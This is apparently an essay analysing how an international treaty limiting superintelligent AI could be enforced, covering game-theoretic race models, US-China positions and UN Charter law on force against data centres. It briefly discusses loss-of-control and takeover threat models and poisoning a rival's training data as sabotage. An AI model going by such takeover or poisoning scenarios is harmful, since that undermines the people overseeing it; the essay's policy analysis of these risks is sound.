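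Advocates of sanctions have two better replies. One is to act while the violator is still assembling its chips, as Abecassis recommends for deterrence by sabotage, because it still stands to lose months of work. For the training run itself, Daley wants monitoring and a rapid procedure for challenges. The other reply is that a finished model still needs chips. The file is easy to copy, but running thousands of copies at high speed takes a great deal of hardware, so cutting off the supply of chips could limit what the violator gained even after training had ended. This would work if the model was dangerous mainly because of how many copies its owner could run, but not if it could do decisive harm from the cluster that trained it.

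## Two doubts about enforcement: that it is unneeded, and that it cannot work

A treaty needs elaborate enforcement only if some state would otherwise break it and a penalty could change that state's mind. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Katzke and Futerman argue that governments that understood superintelligence would want to hold back if their rivals did, so they would need reassurance more than punishment. In *Regulating AI Development* (2026), Steven Koonin, a fellow of Stanford's Hoover Institution and former under secretary for science at the US Department of Energy, calls a comprehensive treaty futile because cheating would be too hard to detect and too valuable to give up.

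### Why a race might defeat its own purpose

The case for an American race to ASI assumes that the first country to build ASI would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and ask what a race would then be like.

A US race to build ASI would risk war because, as under MAIM, a rival might attack the project before it was finished. The United States could avoid this danger if China did not grasp what ASI could do, but then there would be no Chinese project to beat. The United States could try to keep its own project secret, but that seems unlikely to work at such a scale. China might also hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that the United States would have no time for safety. Without better security, Chinese spies could steal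 the work and erase the American lead, but security good enough to stop them would give China more reason to attack.

A race would also make the winner more likely to lose control of its AI. For ASI to give one country a decisive advantage, its abilities would have to grow very fast, since slow progress would let others catch up. But methods of control are least likely to keep pace when growth is fast. And if the winner did keep control, a handful of people in one company or agency would hold a weapon stronger than the rest of the state, which would make a coup much easier. Katzke and Futerman think an American victory could end the liberal democracy it was meant to protect.

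This is a good reply to anyone who wants to race *because* ASI would be all-powerful. It is weaker against a government that only wants a general lead in technology, which Katzke and Futerman agree the United States can pursue without racing to ASI. A government that believes ASI would be that powerful a weapon, but doubts the danger of losing control of it, would still have to worry about war.

### The race as two different games

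Whether these dangers would be enough to make states keep a treaty depends on how each state ranks four outcomes. The scores below are invented for illustration, and a higher score is better for the state.

| Outcome for one state | Trust dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 4 |
| It races alone | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 |

Katzke and Futerman think the AI race is a trust dilemma, in which each state would most like both to hold back but would rather race than be the only one holding back. Suppose a state's payoff is 4 if both hold back, 3 if only the other does, 1 if both race, and 0 if it alone holds back. If *p* is the chance that the other side holds back, holding back is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 1 + 2*p*, so holding back is better when *p* is above 50%. Two states that trust each other enough will therefore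 keep the treaty, while two suspicious ones will race even though both would prefer not to. Inspections can help even if nobody punishes violations, because they raise *p*.

Katzke and Futerman add that verification need not be close to perfect, since mutual restraint is so much better than a race. The scores support this up to a point. If a race were worth 0.2 to each side instead of 1, a state would hold back even if it thought there was only a 17% chance that its rival would. But the chance it requires also depends on the score for holding back alone. If that score is −10, because the rival would then dominate the world, a state must be about 92% sure that its rival will hold back before it does so itself.

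One of their own examples shows the difficulty. They imagine an American government that thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling an ASI, and that there is a 20% chance China will build one if the United States does not. It regards Chinese domination and human extinction as equally bad, so it builds. It would hold back only if it put the chance of a Chinese ASI below 10%. Katzke and Futerman would say that this government ignores the risks of war and of a coup at home. If those raised the total danger of racing to 50%, it would hold back as long as it put the chance of a Chinese ASI below 50%. How good inspections have to be therefore depends largely on how dangerous the race is to the country that wins it.

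In answer to Yudkowsky's call for air strikes, Katzke and Futerman write that once leaders understand the danger, the prospect of conflict "may be enforcement enough". Their view is closer to that of the advocates of force than it looks, because a government that holds back for fear of attack is responding to a threat, even if no treaty mentions one.

Now suppose that racing alone is worth 5. This makes the race a prisoner's dilemma, like the one in Root's model of sabotage, so both states race and end up with 1 when they could have had 4. Trust no longer helps, because a state that is certain its rival will hold back has simply found an opportunity to win. A penalty might help. Let *d* be the chance that other states detect the cheating, *c* the chance that they then carry out their threat, and *F* the cost of the penalty to the cheat. Cheating on a partner who holds back gains 1 point,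 so the penalty deters it only if

*c* × *d* × *F* ≥ 1.

If *d* is 0.25 and *c* is 0.5, one violation in eight brings the penalty, and *F* must be at least 8, twice what a state gets from mutual restraint. A violator that suffered this penalty would end up at −3, worse off than a country whose rival had won the race, and it is hard to think of a trade sanction that would do so much damage. But states that cannot make the penalty harsher can still make it more likely. If inspectors raised *d* to 0.5 and firm commitments raised *c* to 0.8, a penalty of 2.5 would be enough.

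The formula somewhat understates the penalty needed, because it assumes that somebody is left to punish the cheat. If both sides are racing, neither can do much to penalise the other. Allowing for this, the penalty needed for a state that is only 80% sure of its partner's restraint rises from 8 to 10.

No penalty deters a state that values the prize above everything. If racing alone were worth 100, the same odds of detection and punishment would require a penalty of 768, and the required penalty rises without limit as the prize grows. Katzke and Futerman similarly think that promises cannot change a state's choice when it believes its survival is at stake. MIRI and the advocates of MAIM rely on physically stopping the project because that takes the prize away. But if a stopped project left the violator with 0, the other states would have to stop it 96% of the time for holding back to be the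 better choice.

Penalties are also useful if Katzke and Futerman are right that the game is a trust dilemma. A penalty of 8 with a one-in-eight chance of being carried out would lower the confidence a state needs in the other side's compliance, before complying itself, from 50% to 33%. Their argument supports lighter enforcement, but it doesn't show that a treaty could do without any.

### Koonin's three obstacles

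Koonin thinks cheating would be very tempting and very unlikely to be detected. He sees nothing in AI comparable to the clues that can reveal nuclear and biological weapons programmes. Nuclear programmes need reactors and enrichment plants that satellites can see, and materials that inspectors can measure. Biological weapons are harder to find, but companies that make DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and a country might vaccinate its own people before using a germ. But training an AI model with 70 billion parameters on rented computers, he writes, looks the same from the outside as forecasting the weather, and the laboratory could be a bedroom or a bunker.

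He is right about small models and about copying finished ones, but much less so about frontier training. Meta trained a model of that size in 2024 on about 15 trillion fragments of text, which works out at roughly 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That much computation would occupy 1,000 chips for ten weeks, and whoever rented them out would know who the customer was. Katzke and Futerman expect an ASI project to need the very largest data centres, which would set it apart from most civilian AI. They also point out that no economy yet depends on ASI. In research they cite, arms control works best when a weapon is easy to distinguish from civilian technology and is not integrated into the rest of the economy. They accept that this advantage could disappear if training no longer needed such large sites, and they agree with Koonin that a treaty covering AI in general would probably fail.

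Koonin's second obstacle is self-interest. He argues that states keep agreements while compliance demands little of them and abandon them when the sacrifices become visible. His main example is climate policy, where the Kyoto, Copenhagen and Paris agreements have fallen far short of their aims. Canada's withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol, announced in 2011, fits his argument, since meeting its target would have meant buying billions of dollars' worth of emission credits. Koonin expects the problem to be worse for AI because a country that gave it up would lose military power as well as income. He adds that outsiders could see whether democracies complied, whereas authoritarian states could treat compliance as optional.

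The climate comparison is weaker than it appears. A country that cuts its emissions bears the burden now, while the benefits come later and go mostly to others. A government that thought its own ASI project might kill its citizens or provoke an attack would have an immediate, selfish reason to stop. Koonin's argument fits only governments that do not believe this. His account of nuclear weapons also partly favours enforcement, because he says that non-proliferation succeeded only where the United States and its allies put sustained pressure on particular states. Non-proliferation slowed the spread of nuclear weapons but did not prevent it. A similar result would be a partial success for a treaty meant to buy time, but a failure if a single violation could be fatal.

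The last obstacle is that AI is useful. Few voters miss the nuclear weapons their country never built, but Koonin thinks that oncologists, farmers, programmers and teachers would all object to giving up better AI, and that no government could resist them for long. Most of the drafts would let people keep using existing models, so they would lose only the improvements, but those are worth a great deal of money. Share prices slipped in September 2026 at the prospect of a slower build-out, according to *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (Associated Press, 2026). In November President Trump said he was open to reasonable rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value" (quoted in Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026).

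Some political pressure also favours restraint. About eight in ten Americans worry about AI's security threats, and large majorities in both parties favour more regulation, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Frames Unregulated AI as a Way to Keep Ahead of China* (2026). Koonin replies that such complaints are mostly about how companies use AI, not about whether the United States should lead in developing it. But in September, three months after his paper, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower development, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him. Altman said that the companies would need their government's help with international coordination. A slowdown would hurt these men's businesses, and Koonin's account gives no reason to expect them to ask for one.

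Koonin does want governments to negotiate agreements on narrow uses of AI that do great harm and little good, such as designing biological weapons, attacking nuclear command systems and letting weapons kill without human control. Otherwise he wants the United States to stay in the lead and strengthen its defences. Narrow agreements are easier to justify than a limit on training, but some would be harder to check. Inspectors can look for a data centre's building and power supply, but an outsider would struggle to tell whether an officer or a computer had chosen a target. Koonin notes that Niall Ferguson, a historian also at Hoover, shares his alarm but concludes instead that the United States and China should move quickly to a détente based on AI arms control.

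### Which game governments think they are in

American leaders mostly talk as if racing alone were the best outcome. In July 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said the United States had to win the AI race to remain the leading economic and military power. An executive order that November described a race for global technological dominance and compared the task to the Manhattan Project (Common Dreams, 2026). Asked in September 2026 whether the industry should slow down, Trump told reporters "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). Nine days later, in a speech to the United Nations, he dismissed international supervision of AI as a "globalist scheme" (Vanguard, 2026, *Trump rejects international regulation of AI*).

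Katzke and Futerman expect restraint only from leaders who think a race could destroy their own country, and Trump does not appear to be one of them. He has called the warnings a hoax and said that robots are "not going to be taking over the world", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. His conduct therefore does not refute their theory, because he does not seem to meet its main condition. It is also unclear which race he means, since a president can want to win in chips, software and drones without trying to build ASI.

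Chinese leaders talk more about cooperation. In July 2026, Xi Jinping said that AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation" and remain under human control, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *China’s Xi says no country should dominate AI* (2026). In the same speech he objected to "placing one country's security over that of others", which sounds like a complaint about American chip controls (Xinhua, *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body*, 2026). When he met Trump in November, he proposed that the two countries work together to prevent AI security risks, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Homeland Security News Wire article interprets such remarks as a somewhat hopeful sign that Beijing sees unregulated AI as a common threat.

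These speeches are weak evidence of what a state intends. In both games, a state is better off if its rival holds back, so it will call for restraint whether or not it plans to hold back itself. China has a further motive because it is behind. Accepting foreign monitors or stopping a promising project would be much better evidence, because either would set back a state that planned to cheat.

Beijing's reaction to American calls for a slowdown was discouraging. A foreign ministry spokesman said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The state-backed *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook", as NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* reported. Amodei also wants the United States to keep its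 lead and tighten controls on chip exports to China, so a Chinese official could reasonably read his proposal as an offer to slow down once China can no longer catch up.

The two governments have taken small steps towards reassurance. Before the November summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected them to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such exchanges could show each side that the other takes accidents seriously, but not what the other is training. Trump has resisted going further. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said in September, according to CBS News. His resistance is a serious problem for any plan based on assurance, because the leading country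 has to let its rival see enough to know that it has stopped.

The two countries may also be playing different games, and one that prefers to race is enough to start a race. Suppose that the United States scores racing alone at 5 while China scores it at 3. The United States races whatever China does. China would have preferred that both hold back, but it now scores 0 if it holds back and 1 if it races, so it races too. Reassuring China further would not change this. Other states would have to penalise the United States or persuade it that winning is dangerous. Persuasion looks more practical, because American companies design most of the world's AI chips. There is some hope of it, since Trump said in November that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though in the same week he repeated that whoever won would win.

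### What a broken promise would cost

Finke assumes that reputation is the great powers' main reason to comply. He chose this pessimistic assumption so that his proposals would not depend on strong enforcement.

Unlike sanctions, a loss of reputation does not require a council vote. Any government that learns of a breach can decide for itself to trust the violator less, which puts *c* close to 1 in the formula. But with *d* still at 0.25, the loss of reputation would have to take 4 points from the violator, as much as it gains from mutual restraint. Finke points out that a good reputation is especially valuable if countries with and without advanced AI keep trading, and he is not sure they will. A government that expects ASI to supply everything it now imports has little reason to care what its former trading partners think.

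Trump's speech at the United Nations suggests that foreign disapproval does not trouble him much. Still, breaking a treaty harms a state more than refusing to sign one, because other governments also rely on its signature in trade agreements and alliances. The fear of losing that trust would probably be enough to make a great power file its declarations on time and admit inspectors to a site where it had nothing to hide. That fear, like the threat of sanctions, would be weakest when a government believed it was about to complete an ASI.

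## Whether a breach could make military force lawful

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans the use of force and makes no exception for enforcing treaties, and countermeasures must stop short of force. The International Court of Justice was strict about this from its first case. In 1946 mines in the Corfu Channel killed more than 40 British sailors, and the Royal Navy then swept Albanian waters without permission, partly to collect evidence. The Court held Albania responsible for the deaths but ruled that the sweep had violated Albanian sovereignty. On this reasoning, a state with good grounds to suspect a forbidden training run could not lawfully send commandos to inspect the data centre.

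The ban also covers threats of force. In a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the Court said that a threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be. A published promise to bomb rogue data centres could therefore break the Charter even if it was never carried out. So could the threats that MAIM relies on, if the threatened sabotage was destructive enough to count as force. However, states seldom face consequences for making threats, and Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, finds the law on them underdeveloped.

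In the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, the legal scholars Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen recognise three exceptions to the ban on using force: Security Council authorisation, self-defence and the consent of the state concerned. An attack on a treaty violator would have to fit one of these to be lawful.

### Authorisation by the Security Council

Under Chapter VII of the Charter, the Security Council can order sanctions or authorise force once it identifies a threat to the peace, even if no attack has occurred. It described the spread of weapons of mass destruction as such a threat in 2004 and the Ebola epidemic in West Africa as another in 2014, so it could surely say the same of an attempt to build ASI. A strike it authorised would be lawful whether or not the target had joined the treaty.

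A Security Council resolution needs nine votes out of 15 and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. These five must abstain from some votes on the peaceful settlement of their own disputes, but not from votes under Chapter VII, so the Council could never authorise an attack on an American or Chinese data centre if that country objected. After American forces raided Caracas in January 2026, the Council held an emergency session, but nobody proposed a resolution because the United States would have vetoed it, according to the international lawyer Davit Khachatryan in the Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* (2026).

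The Security Council can authorise force against other countries, but it rarely does. In 2011, Russia and China abstained, which let the Council authorise force in Libya to protect civilians. Both complained when the air campaign helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. Strict limits on the aims of an attack, like those in the MIRI draft, might make their votes easier to win another time. The Council has been more careful with banned weapons programmes. When it imposed sanctions on North Korea and Iran in 2006, it cited Article 41 of the Charter, which covers only measures without force.

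If a veto blocks the Security Council, the General Assembly can meet under a 1950 procedure called Uniting for Peace and recommend collective measures. Khachatryan thinks condemnation of an attack by a large majority of the Assembly would carry real weight. A majority in favour of the attack would help the attacker politically, but a recommendation cannot override Article 2(4).

### Iraq and the revival of an old authorisation

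The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in March 2003 without a new resolution, relying on one from 1990. That resolution, number 678, had authorised the states helping Kuwait to use "all necessary means" to drive out the Iraqi army and restore peace in the area. Resolution 687 set the terms of the ceasefire in April 1991, which required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. In November 2002, Resolution 1441 declared Iraq in material breach of its disarmament obligations, gave it a final opportunity to comply and warned of "serious consequences".

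Britain's attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, put the legal case to Parliament three days before the invasion. He argued that Iraq had removed the basis for the ceasefire by breaking its terms, which revived the permission to use force in Resolution 678. American government lawyers reasoned similarly. The theory was not new. After American, British and French aircraft struck Iraq in January 1993, the UN secretary-general, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, had said that the strikes had a mandate under Resolution 678.

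Goldsmith had been less confident in private. On 7 March he advised the prime minister, Tony Blair, that a reasonable case could be made for revival, but that a court might well disagree and a further resolution was the safest course. Critics pointed out that the 1990 permission was for liberating Kuwait, and that in Resolution 687 the Council had kept any further steps for itself. Under Resolution 1441, the Council was to meet to consider any new breach, and on the day it passed the American ambassador assured the other members it had no "hidden triggers". Elizabeth Wilmshurst, the deputy legal adviser at the Foreign Office, resigned because she thought the war unlawful. A Dutch government inquiry concluded in 2010 that the resolutions had given no mandate for the war.

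The critics' argument is stronger, but even the British one would do little to justify using force over a breach of an AI treaty. Britain argued that the breach revived a permission the Security Council had already given, and an AI treaty would have no such permission behind it.

Negotiators could ask the Security Council to authorise force in advance. When the treaty was signed, and the United States and China still agreed, the Council could permit limited force against any state that an independent technical body found to be building ASI. Neither country could later block enforcement with a veto, because the permission would already exist and withdrawing it would take another resolution. The finding would have to come from somebody other than the attacker. In 2003 Goldsmith's legal argument for invading Iraq depended on Iraq having committed further breaches, and Blair himself assured him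 that it had. An advance resolution would be the soundest legal basis for the strikes that MIRI wants. However, the permanent members would almost certainly exempt themselves, and other governments might refuse to join a treaty on those terms.

### Self-defence and the *Caroline*

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The International Court of Justice reads this narrowly. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), it held that only the gravest uses of force count as armed attacks. In 2005, in a case about Uganda sending troops into the Congo, it held that Article 51 does not allow a state to use force to protect its wider security interests.

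Lawyers have argued since 1945 about whether a state must be attacked before it can use force in self-defence. Those who think it can act first usually cite the *Caroline*, an American steamer that had been supplying rebels in Canada. In December 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River at night and destroyed the ship. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later told Britain that it must show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The response also had to be proportionate.

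The *Caroline* test allows pre-emptive force, which is used against an imminent attack, but not preventive force, which is used against a more distant danger. In 2002 the Bush administration argued that imminence had to be reinterpreted for terrorists and hostile states that might strike without warning. In 2004 a panel appointed by the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, rejected this argument. It accepted self-defence against an imminent attack but said governments should take more distant dangers to the Security Council. It wrote that allowing one state to use preventive force on its own would mean allowing every state to do so.

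### Whether a training run could be an imminent attack

Building a weapon is not an attack. In the Nicaragua case, the Court found that international law limits a state's armaments only where the state has agreed to a limit. Lubin examines the law on peacetime preparation for war and finds the Charter's rules ineffective against most of it, particularly where it involves emerging technologies such as military AI. He thinks military AI may need its own treaty. Koh and Walton (2026) likewise argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that the technology leaders' own warnings make international legal efforts to regulate AI urgent. A treaty would prohibit certain training runs that are lawful today, but a prohibited run would still not be an armed attack.

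Corn and Jensen conclude that China's development of AI is "extremely unlikely" to count as an imminent armed attack on the United States. But they were writing about competition for technological advantage, not a machine that might disarm every other country or kill everyone.

The *Caroline* test rests on the assumption that a threatened state can wait until the last moment and still defend itself. The case for stretching imminence to cover ASI is that this may no longer be true. If a small lead in AI soon became decisive, as Delaney thinks it could, a government that waited for missiles to be fuelled might by then be unable to stop them. Some official doctrine already allows for this concern. In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former chief legal adviser to the Foreign Office, proposed that judgements of imminence should consider how likely an attack is, how much harm it would do and whether there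 will be another chance to stop it. The British government adopted his approach in 2017.

But Bethlehem was writing about armed groups that were attacking or planning to attack. The last chance to prevent an attack matters only if somebody intends one, and a government training a very large model may want only economic growth. A breach could be evidence of intent. Falsified chip records and a laboratory under military command would suggest a hostile purpose, although a state might also hide a training run to avoid sanctions. The claim of self-defence would be strongest against a government that had threatened to disarm its rivals with ASI, was days from completing it and had refused every inspection, but many lawyers would reject the claim even then. If the finished system had started wrecking other countries' power grids on its owner's orders, those countries would not need to argue that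 an attack was imminent, because damage on that scale could itself be an armed attack.

The problem with the last-chance argument is that every rival could use it. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* discusses a document by Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, that lists missiles and bombs as the final and most dangerous way to stop China from getting artificial general intelligence first. The article raises the question of whether China would then be justified in bombing American data centres. By the same logic it would be, and its claim would be stronger than the American one while the United States was ahead. The argument also extends beyond AI. Khachatryan objects that a right to attack a state for capabilities it might develop "has no limiting principle".

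Justifying military force by the expected deaths from human extinction removes any remaining limit on its use. A 0.1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths, more than in nearly any war. A government that reasoned this way could justify bombing almost any frontier data centre.

Supporters of the MIRI draft can reply that the treaty supplies the missing limit, since only a state that crossed an agreed threshold could be attacked. A rule confined to treaty violators would indeed be much less dangerous than a general right to use preventive force. But the threshold measures computation, and crossing it is poor evidence of an attack. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP. By their figures, the Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times as much to train its R1 model, and nobody regarded that as an act of war.

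Self-defence also fits badly with the danger MIRI fears most, that developers will lose control of an ASI they never meant to use against anyone. The law has a separate plea of necessity for grave and imminent dangers that nobody intended. In 1967 Britain bombed the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian-registered tanker wrecked outside British waters, to burn its oil before it reached the coast, and no government protested. But the target was an abandoned ship, not another state's territory. Necessity cannot excuse a breach of the ban on aggression, because that ban is a peremptory norm, a rule so fundamental that states may not contract out of it.

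### How governments judged attacks on nuclear sites

After bombing Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, Israel argued that this had been its last chance to act, because an attack after the reactor had started up would have spread radioactive fallout over Baghdad. The Security Council unanimously rejected Israel's claim of self-defence. In Resolution 487, it strongly condemned the attack as a clear violation of the Charter and said that Iraq was entitled to redress. The United States voted in favour, but its ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, explained that Israel had failed to exhaust peaceful means, which left open the possibility that force could be lawful after diplomacy had failed.

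Few governments objected when Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007. Israel offered no legal justification and did not admit to the attack until 2018, so other governments' silence is weak evidence that they thought the attack lawful.

The events of June 2025 came closer to the situation an AI treaty might produce. On 12 June the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The United States could have presented its strikes as enforcement, but in its letter to the Security Council it invoked the collective self-defence of Israel. Other governments disagreed about whether the attacks were lawful. The G7 affirmed Israel's right to defend itself. President Macron of France said the American strikes had no legal basis, although he shared their aim.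 The BRICS countries, including China, India and Brazil, condemned the attacks as violations of international law. The agency had found no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon, which made it hard to argue that a nuclear attack was imminent.

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, two days after negotiations in Geneva that both sides had agreed to continue. They killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and President Trump named regime change as one of the aims. Khachatryan thinks the attack was indisputably illegal, because the Security Council had not authorised it, Iran was not attacking anyone at the time, and bombing a country in the middle of talks violated the duty of good faith in Article 2(2) of the Charter. The attack would also have failed the MIRI draft's conditions, because the draft's Article XII rules out regime change. Yet France, Germany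 and Britain called on Iran to negotiate and avoided saying whether the attack was lawful, while Australia's prime minister supported it. Khachatryan warns that such reactions legitimise the theory behind the strikes.

If enough states claimed a right of preventive force and the rest accepted it, customary law could change. Lawyers at a London conference in October 2026 debated whether the ban on force is undergoing a fundamental shift or another period of intense contestation, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *London Conference On International Law 2026* (2026). They also discussed whether governments help to erode the law by objecting only in private. The evidence so far favours contestation. Too many states still condemn preventive attacks for the practice to count as accepted, and the American letter of 2025 appealed to an existing exception rather than a new one. In the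 Nicaragua case, the Court treated such appeals as confirming the rule. A government that bombed a data centre could probably count on its allies not to call the attack illegal, but it should not expect the same from a court.

### Consent given in advance

A government may invite foreign forces onto its territory, as Mali did in 2013 when it asked France for help against jihadist groups. The MIRI draft depends on a more ambitious kind of consent, in which members agree now to attacks on their own territory that they would oppose when the attacks happened.

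Cyprus accepted a comparable arrangement when it became independent in 1960. Under the Treaty of Guarantee, Greece, Turkey and Britain promised to protect its constitution. If they could not agree on a joint response to a breach, each reserved "the right to take action" with the sole aim of restoring the state of affairs the treaty had created. In July 1974 officers backed by the Greek junta overthrew the Cypriot president, and Turkey invaded five days later, relying on this clause. Cyprus replied that "action" could not mean war. The Security Council demanded an end to foreign military intervention but did not rule on what the clause meant. The Greek Cypriot coup leader soon lost power, but in August Turkey resumed its advance and occupied more than a third of the island. Its troops are still there.

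Article XII is better drafted than the Cypriot clause. It explicitly names military action, requires evidence and forbids permanent occupation. But the Cypriot clause also limited its guarantors to a single aim, and Turkey still went far beyond it. Both texts let the intervening state decide for itself whether the conditions have been met.

The African Union chose a safer design, in which the assembly of heads of state decides whether to intervene and no neighbour can act alone. Article 4(h) of its Constitutive Act, adopted in 2000, gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state in cases of war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. The Union has never used this power. In December 2015 its Peace and Security Council approved a force of 5,000 for Burundi and said it would recommend intervention under Article 4(h) if the government refused to admit the force. Burundi refused,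 and the heads of state decided not to send it. Requiring a collective decision makes abuse less likely, but it also makes intervention less likely, so it would not satisfy MIRI.

Scher and colleagues suggest in a note that states might extend the definition of crimes against humanity to cover researchers who deliberately try to build ASI at humanity's expense. That would let courts prosecute the researchers, but it would not make it lawful to bomb them. Even in Africa, intervention would need a decision by the African Union's Assembly.

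Whether a state can validly consent to force in advance depends on how consent relates to the ban on force in Article 2(4) of the UN Charter. Defenders of advance consent argue that force a state has agreed to is not force against that state, so the ban never applies. Opponents argue that consent must exist at the time of the attack. If a government could bind itself and its successors to accept any future bombing, strong states could bargain or bully weaker ones out of the Charter's protection. The opponents' view seems stronger when the target is actively resisting the attack. Article 103 also supports it, because obligations under the Charter prevail over those in any other treaty.

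Article XII could put the whole MIRI agreement at risk. Under Article 53 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm when states conclude it. The International Law Commission lists the ban on aggression among these norms, and the General Assembly's definition of aggression includes bombing another state's territory. Article 44 of the Convention does not allow states to remove the offending clause and keep the rest. A state that wanted to escape the agreement could therefore argue that Article XII had also invalidated the chip registers and training limits. A court would probably try to avoid that result by reading Article XII as permitting only what the Charter permits, but drafters should still avoid giving a violator this argument.

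### Outsiders and former members

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, an AI treaty could not bind a state that had not consented to it. Even if the treaty authorised force, its members therefore could not rely on consent to justify attacking a non-member. Such an attack could be lawful only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation.

States outside the treaty still have some legal duties. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states are already obliged to regulate AI because human rights law protects the right to life. A Just Security article on AI agents (systems that act on their own) says states arguably also have a duty to take care that agents developed on their territory do not harm people abroad. A government that let a company recklessly pursue ASI might be violating both duties. Other states could then demand that it stop, and perhaps take countermeasures,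 but they would not gain a right to use force. The Security Council could go further and impose the treaty's main limits on every UN member, much as it required all states in 2004 to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists.

Threats of force could also undermine efforts to recruit members. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if it was procured by an unlawful threat of force, and a state that joined to avoid having its data centres bombed could later argue that the treaty was void for this reason. The article does not mention economic pressure, so coalition members who want a reluctant government's signature to last would do better to offer it chips or threaten sanctions.

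A member that gives notice of withdrawal remains bound for the 12 months the draft requires, and it stays responsible for breaches it committed before leaving. Its other duties would normally end when it leaves, but Article 70 of the Vienna Convention lets a treaty provide otherwise, and the MIRI draft keeps Article XII in force against former members. That might work for modest duties, such as protecting secrets learned during inspections. It is much harder to believe that a government's consent to be attacked could still bind it after it had left the treaty and explicitly withdrawn that consent.

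### Which of the MIRI draft's clauses would stand

Most of the draft is lawful, including many of its enforcement measures. The table shows the probable legal status of its main measures under current law.

| Measure | Against a member | Against an outsider or former member |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection and chip monitoring | Lawful, by consent | Needs consent or a Security Council order |
| Sanctions and export bans | Lawful if proportionate | Lawful if they break no other obligation |
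| Sabotage that falls short of force | Possibly lawful as a countermeasure | Doubtful if it coerces the state |
| Seizure of chips on the high seas | Lawful if the ship's flag state has agreed | Needs the flag state's permission |
| Bombing a data centre | Unlawful without an armed attack, Council authorisation or current consent | Unlawful without an armed attack or Council authorisation |
| Promise not to retaliate | Binding, but only after a lawful action | No effect |

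The monitoring articles would give the coalition a lawful way to stop a training run, as long as the violator was using chips that the coalition already monitored. Article VII requires a data centre's chips to be switched off whenever the technical staff cannot make sure that nobody is using them for forbidden training, and it lists remote deactivation among the possible methods of monitoring. These measures would be lawful because, like chip licences, they rest on the member's consent.

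If a state hid chips in breach of the treaty, the breach would do more to make sabotage lawful than to make bombing lawful. Corn and Jensen think that poisoning the data used to train a rival's AI would rarely amount to force, although it might be unlawful interference in the rival's affairs. The United States could not justify such interference as a countermeasure today, because China's research breaks no obligation that would permit a countermeasure. A training run forbidden by a treaty would break such an obligation. Before acting, the saboteur would still have to demand that the violator stop, which would give up much of the surprise. Destructive operations carry more legal risk. Many lawyers think that Stuxnet was a use of force, though no government has said so.

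Other articles would need only small changes. Members can agree to monitor each other by satellite and not to interfere with that monitoring, as the United States and the Soviet Union did. Scher and colleagues also encourage members to help detect dangerous projects in countries outside the treaty. Using satellite images for this would raise few problems, but Lubin notes that states disagree about whether spying and cyber operations violate sovereignty.

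The clause declaring that Protective Actions are not aggression would not work as written. Members can promise not to complain about an attack, but they cannot change what counts as aggression for the Security Council, for a state outside the treaty, or for a court trying the leaders who ordered the attack. The restrictions on territory, regime change and civilian harm are valid as promises. They would be most useful if the Security Council authorised an attack, because it could copy them into its resolution.

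Negotiators could repair Article XII by adding a sentence that says members may use force only in accordance with the UN Charter. The North Atlantic Treaty has similar language. This would keep the rest of the agreement from being void, but it would give members no new right to attack. If the United States and China wanted a broader right, they would have to get it from the Security Council, preferably on the day they signed the agreement.

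## How to decide in advance which breaches justify which response

A member of an AI treaty might file its chip register three weeks late, or it might be two days from finishing a forbidden training run in a bunker. Governments need to agree beforehand how they would respond in each case, because after a breach the accused and the accuser will disagree about how serious it was. Existing proposals give little help. Article XI of the MIRI draft lists four measures that the Executive Council may take after a violation, but does not match them to particular violations. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying and enforcing AI agreements, but does not cover what happens after someone detects a violation. Daley leaves the list of significant breaches to the negotiators.

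### What makes one breach worse than another

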